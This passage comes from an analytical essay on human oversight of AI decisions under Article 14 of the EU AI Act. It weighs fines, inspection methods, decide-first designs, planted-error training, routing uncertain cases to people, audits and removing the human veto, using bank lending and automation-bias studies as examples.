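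An expected fine of 2.5 would keep only one of the banks reviewing. A bank would still gain by stopping if its rival reviewed, but it would do better to review if its rival had already stopped. In the improvement version, where two banks that follow the advice earn 12 each and a lone reviewer earns 6, the expected fine would have to exceed 6. Each bank would then earn 2 less than it would without the fine.

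*Art. 14 Human Oversight*, on the compliance site myctrl.tools, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. If the chance of detection were one in ten each year, the expected annual fine would be €30 million, the cost of 750,000 reviews at €40 each. A bank that handled several million small applications a year could save more than €30 million by ignoring the rule.

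Inspectors may also fine the wrong bank. Let q be the chance that they fine a bank that has stopped reviewing and r the chance that they fine one that still reviews. Reviewing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(q − r) × fine > 3

If q is 10% and r is 5%, the fine must exceed 60. If inspectors can't tell the two banks apart, q equals r and no fine is large enough.

### What inspectors can see

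Inspectors may often be close to that position, because they can check that an officer signed a decision but not that she thought about it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of enforcing Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that staff have had training and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a bank could pass while its officers approved everything unread. An auditor could instead test whether staff notice bad outputs and override them correctly. This requires experts in such experiments, the results may not apply to another workplace, and the employer may have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people when its results are unclear.

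Going to court would not make it much easier to prove that a reviewer paid attention. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision whether automation bias affected it, so courts would probably rely on experts, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention. But a bank that expects this can have its software hold every file open for four minutes, which would make the time stamps poor evidence of attention.

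Override rates would be an even worse target. Green notes that some official guidance treats too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Suppose a regulator required officers to override at least 5% of the recommendations of a model that is right 99% of the time. They would have to override 50 recommendations in 1,000 files, and at least 40 of those overrides would be mistakes.

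Caseloads are much easier to inspect. If ten officers work a combined 70 hours in a day and sign 8,400 files, they have an average of 30 seconds per file. A legal limit on files per officer would be hard to evade, and if inspectors caught nearly every breach, a fine just above 3 would be enough in the trap. Officers might still use the extra time badly, but their employer could no longer undercut a rival by making review impossible.

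### Deciding before seeing the advice

Employers can also redesign the review, for example by making people record their own decision before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that designs that withhold the advice or make people commit to an answer first have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three designs meant to make people think harder all failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

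*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of AI advice with 70 US doctors, who worked through written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven doctors could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using their usual reference sources, then saw the AI's opinion and a summary of where it disagreed with theirs, and could revise their answers.

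| | Average score | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors before seeing any AI advice | 75% | – |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the advice | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who had the AI from the start | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

Both groups did better with the AI than doctors did without it. The differences between the two groups in overall score and time could be due to chance, but doctors who had the AI from the start scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering before seeing the AI's advice therefore did not improve doctors' decisions. The trial can't show whether it would have helped them reject bad advice, because Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately include any.

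The design also had a flaw that others could easily repeat. The doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its supposedly independent opinion, despite instructions to ignore them at that stage. An employer that wants independent opinions from a worker and an AI has to keep each from seeing the other's opinion until both are complete.

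Answering first added only 57 seconds per case for doctors, but doctors in both groups spent more than ten minutes on each case. It would add more time for a loan officer who now clicks after 15 seconds, because the officer would have to start reading the file. A bank could afford that on the bakery's loan, but a bank facing competition could afford it for only a small random sample of $500 loans.

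Protected review time has the same drawback and weaker evidence, since extra time brought only slight or barely significant benefits in the experiments with hotel reviews and student predictions. Pausing only when something looks wrong takes less time. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors take a "time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. This works only if the doctor has examined the patient closely enough to notice the conflict.

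### Planted errors, warnings and rewards

Planting errors in AI advice can show how much help people need to refuse it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

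Telling people which planted errors they missed might make them more careful, and the sepsis article recommends training doctors with deliberately wrong advice. There is little direct evidence that such feedback works. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

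Warnings cost almost nothing, so competition is unlikely to eliminate them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with medical decisions. In the first, they told some people the AI's accuracy and others the equivalent risk of error. Emphasising the risk protected people better from the AI's mistakes. A bank could tell its officers that the model is wrong about 50 times in 1,000 instead of saying that it is 95% accurate. But if the warning made them doubt all advice equally, they would also reject more of the good advice.

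Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) give some support for rewarding accuracy. People with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid people for accuracy, they asked for advice less often, overrode it more and gave more accurate answers. They still admitted ignorance much less than people who had no AI.

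Paying for every correct decision becomes very expensive as models improve. Suppose the bank whose model is wrong 1% of the time paid its officer $600 only for each mistake she corrected, instead of for every correct decision. She would have the same reason to check, and the rewards would average $3.60 per file. The bank would also have to deduct a little over $6 for each override that turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, someone who rejected every recommendation unread would be right 1% of the time and earn an average of $6 per file.

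Rewards of $3.60 per file would hardly affect the profit on the bakery's loan, but they would take about a quarter of the $15 a year that the bank earns on a $500 loan. A worse problem is that the bank never learns whether the applicants the loan officer declines would have repaid, so it could reward her only for overrides that approve a loan. She would then have a reason to look for borrowers to approve while ignoring bad risks that the model had missed.

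### Sending only uncertain cases to people

People can review far fewer files if the software decides the clear cases and sends them the rest. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its 200 least certain recommendations out of 1,000 include 30 of its 50 mistakes. The loan officer still catches 60% of the mistakes she sees and wrongly overrides 3% of the good recommendations:

| Files she reviews | Mistakes corrected | Good advice spoiled | Net gain | Cost at $40 per file |
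| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 | $40,000 |
| The 200 least certain | 18 | 5.1 | 12.9 | $8,000 |

She does more good by reviewing only a fifth of the files because she no longer overrides good advice in the other 800. This assumes she is as accurate on uncertain files as on the rest, but they may be harder for her too. In the chest X-ray experiment, uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate, so people might judge these cases better without seeing the AI's estimate.

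This design should survive competition better than any of the others because it saves money. Many lenders already use a version of it when they send applicants near the cut-off to a person. But a model can give a wrong score with high confidence. If its data don't include the bakery's supermarket contract, it may do so, and the file will never reach the officer who knows about the contract. Letting staff or applicants request a review would help, though it would add some files to review. Managers who want to cut costs can also reduce the number of files sent to a person from 200 to 20, and outsiders may not notice.

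### Objectives, limits and later audits

People can also hand over individual decisions but keep control of the system as a whole. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this being *over the loop*, which means that people set the system's objectives and review its overall performance. Trading firms combine this with limits and kill switches. Green proposes something similar for governments, but before an algorithm is in use. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight would work, and get public approval.

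Audits are cheap enough for lenders to keep doing them during a price war. Checking that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 audits that find no errors. At $40 each, these cost $12,000, or 12 cents per application for a lender with 100,000 applications.

They can also reveal problems that nobody could see in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* discusses a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones. With ten of each, that means three women and four men, a difference that could easily be chance, but with 1,000 of each it means 300 and 400, and chance becomes a very unlikely explanation. A recruiter who approved each rejection separately might never notice the gap.

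But an audit comes too late for the person whose case went wrong. A bank can correct its model after an audit, but by then the bakery may have lost its lease on the second shop. An audit of 300 files will also probably miss a disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Staff who no longer decide cases may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the model's decisions.

The law sometimes forbids this approach. Medicare requires a professional to review each denial made on medical grounds, and the GDPR can entitle people to human intervention in decisions about them. Under these rules, the individual doesn't have to wait for an audit, but it is again hard to prove that the professional paid attention.

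### Removing the veto

A more radical remedy is to remove any veto that makes decisions worse and hold whoever deploys the system responsible for its mistakes. The bail judges' discretion raised misconduct, and in Everett's trial the AI alone scored at least as well as doctors who used it. If such results hold up in practice, the veto harms some of the people it is supposed to protect. Removing it would also stop organisations from blaming a junior employee for the mistakes of a system their leaders chose. Firms that no longer had to show a signature on each decision would not be under pressure to pretend that someone had considered it, and could spend the money on audits instead.

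In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people stopped almost none that the automated check would have missed. Removing routine approval there seems reasonable, as long as people still review the finished work.

The case is weaker where the deployer wouldn't pay for most of its mistakes. Suppose a bad decision costs a customer €100,000 and she can prove the system was at fault 60% of the time. The company's expected payments would match the harm only if it owed her about €167,000 each time she proved it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, uses this calculation to study contracts in which firms promise to pay if work done with AI fails. Such a promise is worth little if the firm doesn't have the money, and courts may refuse to enforce one that far exceeds the actual loss. Some insurers began to exclude generative AI from their cover in January 2026.

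EU law only partly helps people harmed by AI errors. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. That could help an injured patient, but it would do little for a borrower who never learns that a model wrongly rejected her application.

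Green doesn't support simply removing people either, because governments would then depend on algorithms that nobody had properly justified. An employer that wants to abolish a veto should at least have to show that the veto does harm, using the same figures that would justify keeping it: how often the advice is right, how many mistakes people catch, and how often they override good advice. It should also have to show this for each type of case, since the trade-credit experiment found that discretion helped only with customers the model had little information about.
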